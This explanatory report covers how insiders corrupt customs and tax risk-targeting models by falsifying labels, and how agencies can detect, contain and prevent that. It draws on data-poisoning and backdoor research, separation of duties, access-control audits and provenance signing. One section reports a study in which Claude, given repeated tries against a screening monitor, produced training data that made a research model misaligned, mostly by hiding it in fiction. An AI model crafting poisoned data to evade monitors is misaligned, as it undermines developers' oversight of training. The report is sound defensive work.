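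Small caseloads cause false alarms too. If 8% of shipments contain fraud, an honest inspector who checks 30 of them has an 8% chance of finding none. With 16 such inspectors, the chance that at least one finds none is about 75%, but it falls to about 0.4% if each checks 100 shipments. If caseloads are unequal, a rule that flags anyone who found no fraud will therefore mostly flag newcomers and part-time staff.

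These comparisons can also miss real corruption. The steered shipments at Toamasina averaged about 34 per pairing of inspector and broker in each half-year. By the earlier estimate, honest inspectors would have recorded about five frauds in those 34 shipments, and the favoured inspectors recorded about four. Nobody could detect a difference that small in a single pairing. The economists detected it only by combining thousands of declarations, using the excess interaction share to decide which ones to group.

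Random assignment makes the comparison fairer because it gives each inspector a similar mix of cases. If someone is steering shipments to particular inspectors, the caseloads themselves are part of the scheme. Like the excess interaction share, these comparisons fail if every inspector is equally corrupt.

### Blind re-inspection

In a blind re-inspection, someone who does not know the first result checks a finished case again. An inspector who sees that a colleague has already written "no fraud found" may look less carefully or hesitate to disagree. The first inspector should also have to submit the result before cases are drawn for re-inspection. Otherwise, a corrupt inspector could lie only in the cases that were not selected.

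Suppose the agency rechecks a share q of closed cases, chosen at random. A given false result escapes with probability 1 − q, so all m false results escape with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If the agency rechecks 2% of cases, it has about a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50 false results, and about an 87% chance with 100.

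The formula assumes that every second inspection finds the fraud and reports it. In practice some of the goods may have gone, or the second inspector may have taken a bribe. If g is the probability that the goods are still there and d the probability that the second inspector finds and reports the fraud, then q becomes q × g × d:

| Situation, with 2% of cases selected | 50 false results | 100 false results |
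|---|---|---|
| Goods present, all second inspectors honest | 64% | 87% |
| One second inspector in 16 bribed, chosen at random | 61% | 85% |
| Goods still present in only a quarter of the cases | 22% | 39% |
| Bribed second inspector in every selected case | 0% | 0% |

A few bribed inspectors make little difference if nobody can choose who does the recheck. At a port like Toamasina, where inspectors typically finished their assessment within a day, a much bigger problem is that the goods may leave before they can be rechecked. Tax audits rarely have this problem. The customs agency could draw containers for rechecking as soon as the inspector submits a result, and hold the selected ones for a few more hours. If the goods have already gone, it has to rely on images, weights and the importer's accounts.

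At Toamasina, a 2% recheck would have meant about 320 re-inspections a year. With an estimated 140 fraud records missing over almost three years, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 94%. If ten inspectors had each entered 14 of the false results, the chance of catching a given inspector would have been only 25%. If the port had used the same 320 rechecks on the riskiest tenth of declarations, it would have covered 20% of them, and the chance of catching an inspector whose 14 false results were all in that tenth would have risen to 96%.

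Honest inspectors also miss things, so the agency should look for an inspector whose findings conflict with second inspections much more often than those of colleagues with similar cases.

### Methods from poisoning research

Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to find or contain poisoned records using only the data and the model. Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences, all from computer vision, into six families. Inspection records are in one respect harder to clean than images, because a person can see that a picture of a dog is wrongly labelled "parrot", but nobody can tell from a customs declaration what was in the container.

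One way for an agency to find manipulated records is to train a model with and without each record, test both versions on cases it trusts, and discard the record if including it makes the model clearly less accurate. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) reports that this method caught every message in a crude attack meant to make a filter block ordinary email, and rejected no normal messages. The method could not identify the messages in an attack aimed at one particular future email, because they had too little effect on how the filter classified the test emails.

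An inspector protecting one importer is in a similar position to the second attacker. In the earlier example of 20 false labels among 100,000, removing one false label would not noticeably change the model's overall accuracy. The test cases may also include false results recorded by the same inspector, and training on a false record would then make the model look more accurate.

Other methods look for records that stand out from their surroundings. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that takes the images a network assigned to each class and splits them into two groups according to the network's internal signals. The network assigns poisoned images to a class for a different reason than genuine ones, so the poisoned images tend to form their own group. On handwritten digits, the method identified almost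 all of them. It could work against a backdoor in customs data, because the triggered declarations share a pattern. It could miss an inspector's false results, which need not have anything unusual in common and may be scattered among thousands of honest ones.

Huang and colleagues describe a simpler check, which keeps a record only if its label matches the majority label among the records most like it (its nearest neighbours). This could do harm in customs, because most shipments contain no fraud even in risky groups. Suppose 30% of similar shipments contain fraud, inspectors labelled them correctly, and the check uses the five nearest. Fraud will be the majority label only about 16% of the time, so the check would discard about 16% of the false "no fraud found" labels but 84% of the genuine "fraud found" labels.

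An investigator can also start from a suspicious prediction and trace it to the training records that influenced it most. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang estimated how a prediction would change if a record were missing from the training data, without retraining the model each time. They also changed the model's answer for 57% of 591 test images of dogs and fish by slightly altering a single training image, chosen separately for each test image.

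The estimate assumes that the model reacts smoothly to small changes, which is less true of decision trees. A more basic problem is that a label's influence doesn't show whether the label is false. The importer in the earlier example had 50 inspected shipments and nine recorded frauds, a rate of 18%. Removing any one "no fraud found" result raises the rate to 18.4%, whether that result was true or false.

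Removing one inspector's results at a time is more informative. Suppose the corrupt inspector handled 20 of the 50 shipments and recorded no fraud, while 15 honest inspectors handled two each. Without the corrupt inspector's results, the fraud rate is nine out of 30, or 30%. Removing any one honest inspector's results instead leaves the rate between about 15% and 19%. A corrupt inspector could avoid standing out by hiding only a few of the frauds, but the importer would then gain little from the bribe.

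The last method limits the damage from poisoned records instead of finding them. The agency divides the training records into separate groups, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote, so each false record can affect only one model. Suppose 101 models vote 71 to 30 to inspect a shipment. Even if false records had changed 20 of those votes, the result without them would have been at least 51 to 50 for inspection. The mathematical guarantee that no 20 false records could have changed the decision is called a certificate.

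In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) guaranteed that at least half of their test images of handwritten digits would be classified the same way even if someone inserted more than 500 images into the training data. For small colour photographs, the same guarantee covered only nine inserted images. Huang and colleagues note that methods of this kind tolerate only a tiny share of poisoned records and often make the model less accurate. An inspector who falsifies results for years could easily exceed that limit.

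An agency could adapt the method to insiders by putting all of an inspector's records in the same group. With 16 inspectors and a vote of 11 to 5, the result would stand even if two inspectors had falsified everything they recorded. But each model would learn from only a sixteenth of the data. In the example, an honest inspector has only two of the importer's shipments and a 49% chance of finding no fraud in either, so many of the models would have little evidence against the importer in their training data.

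The guarantee would also fail if the models shared a feature such as the importer's past fraud rate, because one inspector's false results would reach every group through that feature. The guarantee does not protect against a data scientist who can change how the program divides the records or counts the votes.

### Provable detection and its conditions

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a successful trigger attack must leave a detectable sign. The test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data.

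1. For each case, each model gives every possible label a p-value, which measures how typical the case would be with that label.
2. Each model keeps the labels whose p-value is above a threshold ε. These form its prediction set.
3. If the two sets have no label in common, the test flags the case.

If both datasets are clean and independent, each prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Both contain it with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, this upper bound is 9.75%.

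The other half of the proof depends on how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. The clean model must reject the attacker's label, and the poisoned model must accept only that label. The sets of labels the two models accept then cannot overlap, so the test always flags the case. A weaker attack may still help the attacker without meeting this definition.

In tests on small colour photographs, the method missed between 1.2% and 1.4% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones when the attack altered 1% of the training images. When the attack altered only one image in 50,000 (0.002%), it still succeeded 69% of the time, and the method missed about 48% of the triggered images. The method also worked against Witches' Brew, an attack that changes the model's answer for one image by making tiny alterations to others. It missed 9% of cases and gave false alarms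 in 3%, although the attack itself succeeded only 35% of the time.

A customs agency would need a set of trusted records large enough to train a model, perhaps from blind re-inspections. Even then, the test would probably miss ordinary label flipping. In the running example, false results lower the importer's learned fraud rate from 30% to 18%. "No fraud found" is a plausible outcome at either rate, so both prediction sets would include it. The test would therefore raise no alarm, even though inspections would stop if the threshold were 20%.

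The theorem doesn't cover attacks that add new records to the dataset, and the test doesn't cover tampering with the training code. These exclusions matter in customs, where a broker can file new declarations and a data scientist can edit the code.

### Training data that passes a screen

Screening the content of training data can fail if the attacker can practise against the screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at the AI company Anthropic. They told Claude, the company's language model, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data, and Claude could test its attempts on that monitor.

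Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the test one-sided. The monitor is one of several defences at Anthropic, and the company never deployed the misaligned models.

The result gives an enforcement agency reason to limit who can run the screen and not to treat a pass as proof that data are clean. A data scientist who can submit records repeatedly could keep the ones that pass, whereas an inspector would normally not learn which records passed. But inspection records differ a great deal from stories. A story has plenty of room to hide an unwanted lesson, while an inspection record has only a few fixed fields and a label. Still, a corrupt inspector who falsely records "no fraud found" hardly needs to disguise it, because that is the most common entry in the database.

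Some harmful training data look harmless to anyone who reads them. In research Anthropic published in 2025, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model. A fraud model trained from scratch on inspectors' results does not share a base model with another model.

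Researchers have therefore also tried to judge records by their effect on the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines the gradient of each training example, the direction in which learning from it would push the model's parameters. Examples with very different content can push a language model in a similar direction, so the method can help find data that look harmless but weaken the model's safety training. It would be less useful against false inspection results, because two identical declarations labelled "no fraud found" have the same gradient even if one container held only the declared goods and the other held cocaine.

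### After an alarm

With no documented repair of a poisoned enforcement model to follow, the steps below combine ordinary security practice with inferences from the research.

An investigator should first preserve the evidence by copying the inspection records, access logs, targeting rule set, training code and model file before anyone corrects them, and storing the copies where the suspects cannot reach them. Retraining too soon could overwrite the only model that shows the manipulation's effects. The original labels are also worth keeping after correction, because a court may need to see what the inspector wrote.

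The next task is to find the affected cases. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails, which record which user changed which data, partly because they help identify the culprit after an attack. An investigator who has one false result can list everything else that inspector recorded, then check other inspectors' results for the same client. The list should also include shipments that nobody inspected because a model trained on the false results gave them a low score.

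The agency then has to decide what to do with the suspect labels. In the running example, the corrupt inspector recorded "no fraud found" for 20 of the importer's 50 shipments, and about six of those results were false:

| Treatment of the 20 suspect labels | Importer's recorded fraud rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 18% |
| Change all of them to "fraud found" | 58% |
| Remove them from the training data | 30% |

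Removal gives the right answer here because the 20 shipments were typical of the importer. If someone had steered the worst shipments to this inspector, and half of them contained fraud, the true rate would be 38% but removal would still give 30%. The agency should therefore use shipment weights, images, exporters' records and audits to correct as many labels as it can, and remove only those it cannot settle.

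When the agency retrains, it should start from scratch with code that someone has checked, since a backdoor may survive if training continues from the old model. It can then score the same past declarations with the old and new models. Auditors can later examine the shipments that only the new model would have sent to inspection.

Removing any records can shift a model, so a change in the client's score does not by itself show that the false labels caused it. As a control, the agency could train several more models, each time keeping the suspect labels and removing the same number of comparable records by honest inspectors. If the client's score changes just as much, the false labels probably had little effect.

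If investigators suspect a trigger, they can add it to copies of known fraudulent declarations and check whether the new model still lowers their scores. Unchanged scores would rule out only that trigger. If inspections of the client had stopped, correcting old labels cannot show what it has shipped since then, so the agency also needs honest inspections of new shipments.

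## Separation of duties and access control

The checks described so far are meant to detect manipulation after someone has entered a false result or altered a model. An agency can also prevent some manipulation through separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Separation of duties depends on access control, the rules that determine which accounts can read or change which data.

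### Where the principle comes from

Accountants separated duties long before computers. When a company buys goods, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment. An employee who did all three could pay for goods that never arrived.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into a model for computer systems. Under the Clark-Wilson model, staff cannot edit protected records directly. They have to use certified programs, and the system keeps a list of permitted combinations:

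(user, program, data)

An inspector's entry might be (inspector 7, "record a result", declarations assigned to inspector 7). Inspector 7 then couldn't change a colleague's result or edit an importer's fraud rate. Each program must also write to a log that nobody can erase, and the person who certifies a program must not be able to run it.

These rules can ensure that the right person entered a result, but not that the result matches what was in the container. Clark and Wilson recognised that a computer normally cannot observe the real world, so they relied on separation of duties to keep records accurate. A false delivery record, for example, should conflict with what other employees know. Inspection results lack this protection because the same person opens the container and writes the label. Blind re-inspection of a sample is a cheaper substitute for sending two inspectors to every red-lane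 container, which would roughly double the cost.

US federal executive agencies must follow the government's internal-control standards, the Green Book, whose current version took effect with the 2026 fiscal year, according to GAO's *The Green Book*. The standards' text, GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, requires managers to consider separating the authority to approve something, custody of it and record-keeping for it. Changes to computer systems need authorisation, documentation, testing and independent review. In a footnote on AI, GAO tells managers to control the risks from its data sources and from later processing of the data. GAO acknowledges that separating duties cannot completely prevent managers from overriding controls, because employees may collude.

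NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system carries it out, and least privilege, which gives each account only the access its user's work requires. NIST also wants different people to administer access and the audit function, since one person with both roles could grant access and hide how someone used it.

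Separation can also apply to individual cases instead of whole jobs. Under a dynamic policy, two analysts may both write and approve rules, as long as neither approves their own. Nash and Poland give a commercial example of such a policy. They also examine a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and judge its policy sensible, although it does not meet the rules of Clark and Wilson's 1987 model. An agency can therefore get much of the benefit without implementing that model exactly.

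### Who should make which change

Neither GAO nor NIST prescribes how to divide duties in risk-targeting systems. The table below applies their general principles to four kinds of change that could protect a client.

| Change | Proposes | Approves | Installs | Reviews later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting rule | Risk analyst | Analyst from another unit | IT operator | Internal auditor |
| Label correction | Investigator with new evidence | Supervisor from another team | Database administrator | Auditor who checks the evidence |
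| Retraining run | Data scientist | Official responsible for the training data | IT operator, using approved code | Second data scientist, who repeats the run |
| Model release | Data scientist | Head of risk management, after an independent test | IT operator | Auditor who compares scores from the old and new models |

Label corrections need particular care because some are legitimate. If an importer wins an appeal, for instance, "fraud found" should become "no fraud found". The approver should see the appeal decision itself, and the system should keep the original label beside the new one.

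The choice of records for a retraining run can matter as much as their labels. A data scientist could remove a client's recorded frauds from the training data by excluding one port or starting the training period a month later. The person approving the run should therefore see which records it leaves out and how many of them are frauds, broken down by importer.

Some combinations of roles would let one person defeat the whole arrangement:

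| One person must never | Because that person could |
|---|---|
| Propose and approve the same change | Exempt a client alone |
| Approve a change and install it | Install something other than the approved version |
| Assign cases and inspect them | Take a client's shipments and pass them |
| Inspect a shipment and correct its label | Record fraud, demand a payment and then delete the finding |
| Train a model and run its acceptance test | Design the model to pass that test |
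| Manage user accounts and approve changes | Create a false user and act as both people |
| Manage access and manage the logs | Grant improper access and erase the evidence |

Two analysts can safely take turns as proposer and approver. The last two pairs of duties need permanent separation, because someone who controls accounts or logs can affect every later change.

### One rule change under two-person approval

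Suppose a bribed analyst wants to cut an importer's red-lane share from 90% to 20%. The importer files about 50 declarations a quarter.

1. The analyst enters the new percentage and a reason. The software adds the old percentage and a date on which the change will expire.
2. The software applies the proposed rule to last quarter's declarations. It reports that inspections of this importer would have fallen from 45 to 10, and that no other company would have been affected.
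3. The software picks an approver by lot from ten qualified analysts in other units. The approver notices that the change helps only one company, finds no evidence to justify it and refuses.
4. Had the approver agreed, the software would have calculated a hash of the rule, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The IT operator could then have installed only a version with the same hash.
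5. A week later, an auditor would have compared the rule in use with the approved version.

The test in the second step matters because an analyst can disguise an exemption. A rule such as "Reduce inspections for importers in group C" looks routine unless the approver can see that group C has only one member.

This procedure would stop an analyst acting alone if the approver pays attention. If honest approvers recognised only half of the improper requests, a bribed analyst with no accomplice would still succeed half the time. Approvers may sign without much checking if their manager expects them to clear 50 requests in a morning.

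Two-person approval also does not stop an inspector from recording "no fraud found" for a shipment that the rules correctly selected, or an analyst with legitimate access to the rule set from sending a copy to a broker. Least privilege reduces the number of people who could leak the rules, but some analysts have to read them.

### Collusion, shared accounts and emergencies

Suppose two of the ten approvers have also taken bribes, and that honest approvers refuse every improper request. If the analyst can choose the approver, the change is certain to go through. If the software chooses by lot, the chance is 20%, and with two approvers it falls to about 2%:

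2/10 × 1/9 = 1/45 ≈ 2.2%

Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random to make collusion riskier. Random selection loses much of its value if an analyst can withdraw a refused request and try again. If each request goes to one approver and one in five approvers would collude, five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of success. The system should therefore keep refusals on record and send a repeated request to someone who can see them.

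Careless approvers also weaken the lottery. If the eight honest approvers recognise only half of the improper requests, an improper request has a 60% chance of approval with one approver and about a 36% chance with two. The second figure assumes that the approvers judge independently, and it will be higher if each expects the other to do the checking.

An additional signature from the same chain of command may add little protection. In Indonesia, one directorate drew up the targeting rules and another loaded them, but this division protects against a bad rule only if the second directorate reviews what it loads.

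A shared administrator account can let one person bypass two-person approval. Someone who knows the password may be able to edit the rule directly in the database, reset an approver's password or change the number of approvals required. The log would show that the change came from the administrator account, but not which person made it. NIST advises organisations to consider this lack of accountability before allowing shared accounts, and to change the password whenever someone leaves the group. It also recommends logging the use of privileged functions and reporting unusual activity. At Toamasina, counting how often staff used the administrator account could have raised the alarm.

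An agency can give each administrator a personal account for ordinary work and require two people to unlock the rarely used functions that bypass normal approval. The catalogue includes dual authorisation for system changes and limits on privileges in the live system. These measures work only if they cover every route to the database, including the accounts that programs use to communicate with one another.

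Some emergencies leave no time for a second person's approval. NIST allows an audited override of access controls in limited circumstances, such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's ability to carry out critical work. It also calls for emergency accounts to expire automatically after a set period. At a port, a corrupt manager could cite a backlog of containers to declare an emergency, then use the override to release a client's goods along with hundreds of other shipments.

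Requiring fewer approvals to add an inspection than to cancel one can limit this risk. A single officer who receives a tip about explosives could send a container to the red lane immediately, while two people would still have to agree to take one out. Officials could also abuse an override that only adds inspections, either to extort an importer or to overwhelm inspectors with false alarms, so it should expire within hours and an auditor should review every use.

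### Rotation, outside operators and small agencies

Rotation means moving people between duties so that corrupt partnerships have less time to form. NIST suggests it for dual authorisation. Evidence from Toamasina gives rotation some support, because new inspectors were much less involved in the steering. But the study did not test rotation, and new inspectors may also be worse at recognising fraud.

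A predictable rota is also vulnerable to collusion. If ten approvers each serve for one month, an analyst with one accomplice among them can wait for the accomplice's turn. If the software instead picks an approver at random for each request, waiting gives no advantage, and every attempt has a 90% chance of reaching someone honest. Random selection is therefore better than rotation for approvals. Rotation is more useful for jobs such as inspection, where staff build relationships with local brokers over time.

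Hiring an outside operator can put an important step beyond the reach of the agency's own staff. Madagascar's customs gave GasyNet the job of assigning inspectors, which kept that step out of staff hands until IT staff found a way to withhold declarations from GasyNet. The operator's employees are also insiders, and they may be harder for the agency to supervise. GAO tells managers to consider how a service organisation affects the completeness, accuracy and validity of the information they exchange. Comparing customs' list of declarations with GasyNet's was a check on completeness.

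The main difficulty for a small agency is finding enough people. Suppose it makes 20 rule changes a month and each review takes half an hour. That is only ten hours of work, but a team of three analysts has at most two possible approvers for each request. If one of those two has taken a bribe, choosing between them at random gives a corrupt proposer a 50% chance of approval. When both are on leave, staff may share passwords to get urgent work done.

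Where there are too few staff to separate duties, GAO requires managers to design other controls. US defence rules for government purchase cards are stricter in that a unit that cannot give the key duties to different people must request a waiver, according to *Separation of Duties*, and the system produces a report of users whose roles conflict. A small customs agency could adopt both the waiver and the report, so that someone outside the team can at least see any exception.

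An agency could borrow an approver from the finance ministry or delay non-urgent changes by a day so an outside auditor can review them. If it can separate only a few duties, it should probably start with managing accounts and approving changes, because one person with both powers can impersonate everyone else. Separating control of the logs should come next, since later reviews depend on them.

### The 2026 audit of US customs

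Written standards give little protection if ordinary users can take over privileged accounts. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit of access controls at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Wilkinson (2026), in *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, reported that every user of CBP's network, more than 76,000 employees, contractors and others, had access to a highly privileged service account. Service accounts are normally meant for programs, so activity on one may not be traceable to a person.

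Any of these users could have changed passwords, system permissions or security settings, or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the auditors also found more than 100 paths by which users could gain administrator rights without authorisation. CBP could not identify all the privileged accounts on its network.

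The agency was also slow to remove access that people no longer needed:

| Group the auditors checked | Share with the problem |
|---|---|
| Accounts of employees who had left | 20% not disabled promptly |
| Accounts of contractors who had left | 15% not disabled promptly |
| Employees who had moved to another post at CBP | 17% kept access they no longer needed |

CBP attributed the problems partly to human error and to its inability to track changes in access accurately over time. It accepted all 12 recommendations, revoked the excessive privileges the auditors identified, and ran a scan that found no similar misconfiguration. The inspector general closed one recommendation based on this evidence. Others stayed open, including one on monitoring, and Wilkinson reported that the inspector general still wanted proof that CBP had analysed the 100-plus paths and removed unnecessary access. CBP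 had set itself a deadline of the end of August for several other fixes, including a new way to remove departed contractors from its directories.

The audit found a weakness but did not prove that anyone had manipulated targeting data. Neither news report describes anyone misusing the account or establishes whether it could have been used to reach CBP's targeting systems. If it could, two-person approval would have offered little protection, because someone using the account could have reset two analysts' passwords, proposed a change as one and approved it as the other, and the log would have shown the change as proposed and approved by two authorised people.

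The number of users also affects the risk. If only one in 10,000 were willing to take a bribe, about eight of the 76,000 would be, although most would not have known that the access existed. HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access* describes earlier audits in which the inspector general found failures similar to CBP's at the department's agencies for immigration services, immigration enforcement and disaster relief.

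### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act's main duties on data and model security apply to high-risk systems. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, and to make the data as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it operates. These records should help an investigator reconstruct a decision, but the article does not specifically require a record of who changed each training label.

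Article 15, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. It also requires measures against data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate. A bribed inspector is neither unauthorised nor obviously a third party, so a narrow reading of the first requirement would exclude the most likely attacker. The wording on poisoning has no such limit, and neither does the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It would be safer for an agency to assume that Article 15 covers insiders.

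Article 10 may be more useful against insiders because its requirement on errors applies to false labels, whether deliberate or not. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, an importer could disappear from the inspection data after receiving a low score.

Many enforcement systems will not have to meet these requirements. Recital 59 of the EU AI Act says that systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A model that selects tax returns for ordinary audits would normally fall outside that category. A recital guides the interpretation of the law but does not create a separate exemption, and the boundary can be unclear, for example if customs uses the same score to check import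 duty and to find cocaine for a criminal investigation.

Even then, the high-risk category for law enforcement mostly covers the assessment of people, such as the risk that someone will commit an offence. A system that scores containers or companies may fall outside it, whatever the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such questions, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* noted that they were still a draft in July 2026.

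An amendment that entered into force on 27 July also delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists AI used in law enforcement among the systems affected. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply to federal systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply. The memorandum does not specify who may correct a label or approve a retraining run.

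Each agency decides which of its AI uses are high-impact. An audit-selection model plausibly qualifies, because an audit burdens a particular taxpayer. But an agency could argue that the score is only a suggestion and that an employee makes the decision. That argument is easier to make for a score used to select containers for inspection.

The EU Act and the US memorandum both exclude software that only follows rules people have written, so a purely hand-written set of targeting rules would be exempt, even though officials can use one to protect a client directly. In the United States, the Green Book fills part of this gap because it applies to an agency's operations whether or not they involve AI. Customs and tax agencies in other countries, where most of the documented cases occurred, can adopt it but are not required to.

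## Provenance records and selection that can be verified

Separation of duties limits who can change a label, a rule or a model. A provenance record is a protected history of where a piece of data or a model came from and who changed it. An auditor can use it to check whether someone got around those limits. An ordinary database log is weak evidence because an administrator may be able to edit it. Cryptography can allow even someone outside the agency to detect such edits.

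### How a log exposes a change

The cryptographic hash, the short code that would expose a change to an approved rule, works for any record or file. The same input always gives the same code, and a changed input almost certainly gives a different one. The made-up hash below is far too weak for real use, but it is simple enough to check by hand. It writes each inspection result as a number, the shipment number followed by 1 for "fraud found" or 0 for "no fraud found", and then calculates:

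new code = remainder of (31 × previous code + result) ÷ 997

The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. Suppose an administrator later changes the result for shipment 102 from fraud to no fraud:

| Shipment | Original result | Code in the log | Code recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | No fraud found (1010) | 13 | 13 |
| 102 | Fraud found (1021) | 427 | 426 |
| 103 | No fraud found (1030) | 309 | 278 |

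An auditor who recalculates the codes finds that the last two no longer match. The administrator could overwrite those codes too, so the agency has to send the latest code to someone outside the agency, for example the national audit office, every evening. An auditor who received the code 309 will notice that the last code in the log is now 278.

With only 997 possible codes, a forger could easily find a false entry that produces the right code. SHA-256, a hash widely used in practice, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes.

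A hash shows that a record changed, and a digital signature links the record to the person who signed it. Each inspector signs with a private key that stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the inspector's public key. The software calculates a hash and signs that short code instead of the whole file, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for machine-learning files. An administrator who altered the result for shipment 102 would need the inspector's private key to produce a matching signature.

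An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A person who corrects a label adds the correction as a new entry and signs it.

For large databases, the software can hash the records in pairs, then hash the resulting codes in pairs, and repeat until one code, the root, remains. An auditor can then confirm that a particular result is among 100,000 using only that result, the root and 17 other hashes, because 17 rounds of pairing can cover 131,072 records. The auditor doesn't have to see any other trader's data.

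### From an inspection result to a score

An agency can link these records so that each one contains the hash of the one before it:

| Record | Main contents | What a mismatch could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection result | Declaration, outcome, time, inspector's signature | A label that someone edited later |
| Dataset version | Hashes of the results included, reasons for leaving others out | Cases dropped or added before training |
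| Training run | Hashes of the dataset and code, settings, random seed | Training on unapproved data or code |
| Model file | Hash of the file and of the training run | An altered or swapped model |
| Score | Hashes of the model and rule set, the features used, time | A score from an unapproved model or rule |

Suppose police find cocaine in a container that the system had scored as low-risk. An investigator traces the score back to the model, the training run and the dataset. The dataset contains three recorded frauds by the importer, but the inspection log contains 15. Every signature may be valid, because the data scientist who left out the other 12 also signed the dataset, so the omission can be found only by comparing the dataset with the log.

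*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that publishes codes for the dataset, the starting language model, the settings and the finished model of each training run, along with a proof that connects them.

The provenance chain has to cover everything that affects how a case is treated. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's accompanying templates and settings, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing and checking the whole package prevents this attack. If a customs agency signed only its model file, someone could raise the inspection threshold from 0.01 to 0.012 without invalidating the signature.

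### Guidance and tools

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI data (NSA, 2025). The guidance, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), explicitly mentions insider threats. It recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of data changes and having whoever revises the data sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the agency should stop the run and audit the database.

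Software developers already use several kinds of provenance record. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA, a framework for protecting software supply chains, records who or what built a program, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of its components. The related in-toto framework covers signed claims about individual steps. A machine-learning bill of materials lists the datasets and software behind a model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that one such format, CycloneDX, is now the standard ECMA-424, while a proposal for records that extend from training data to model output is still an Internet-Draft. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that none of these records automatically proves that a system meets its requirements or that a person had authority to act.

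Tools for signing models are more mature. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). In the recommended method, described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the signature goes into a log that others can monitor. An insider who signed an unauthorised model in the organisation's name would leave an entry in that log. At launch, support for datasets and training records was planned but not yet available.

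NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI. But signing achieves little unless someone checks the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking them when a model goes into service was still a manual step.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also notes that a signature does not guarantee good performance or fairness. A model trained on a bribed inspector's results can still have a valid signature.

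### Proving which data trained a model

An auditor with access to the data can repeat the training run and compare the result with the model in use. The two may not match exactly even without tampering, because different computers may round decimal numbers differently. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a version of XGBoost that uses a fixed number of digits. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard version's.

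Sometimes the auditor can't see the data, for instance because tax records are confidential or a contractor wants to protect its model. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. ZKBoost uses such a proof to show that a particular model was produced by running XGBoost on a particular dataset. The agency fixes the model and the dataset in advance by publishing a code for each.

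The proof for a model of 100 trees, using a table of 30,001 credit card clients, took about 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one. The two sides exchanged 61 GB. For a larger forestry table, the proof took 53 minutes on the fast network and 93 minutes on the slower one, and the two sides exchanged 154 GB. For random forests, Melissaris and colleagues needed 26 minutes for 262,144 records on the local network, compared with 155 minutes for an earlier method. An agency that retrains its model every week could probably handle these running times and data transfers.

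Proofs of training take much longer for large neural networks. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite one method that needs about 15 minutes for each training step and another that takes around 100 hours even on a small image dataset. Their own method proves how a model performed on test cases, but not which data trained it. The developer commits to a fixed model before the auditor chooses the test cases. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

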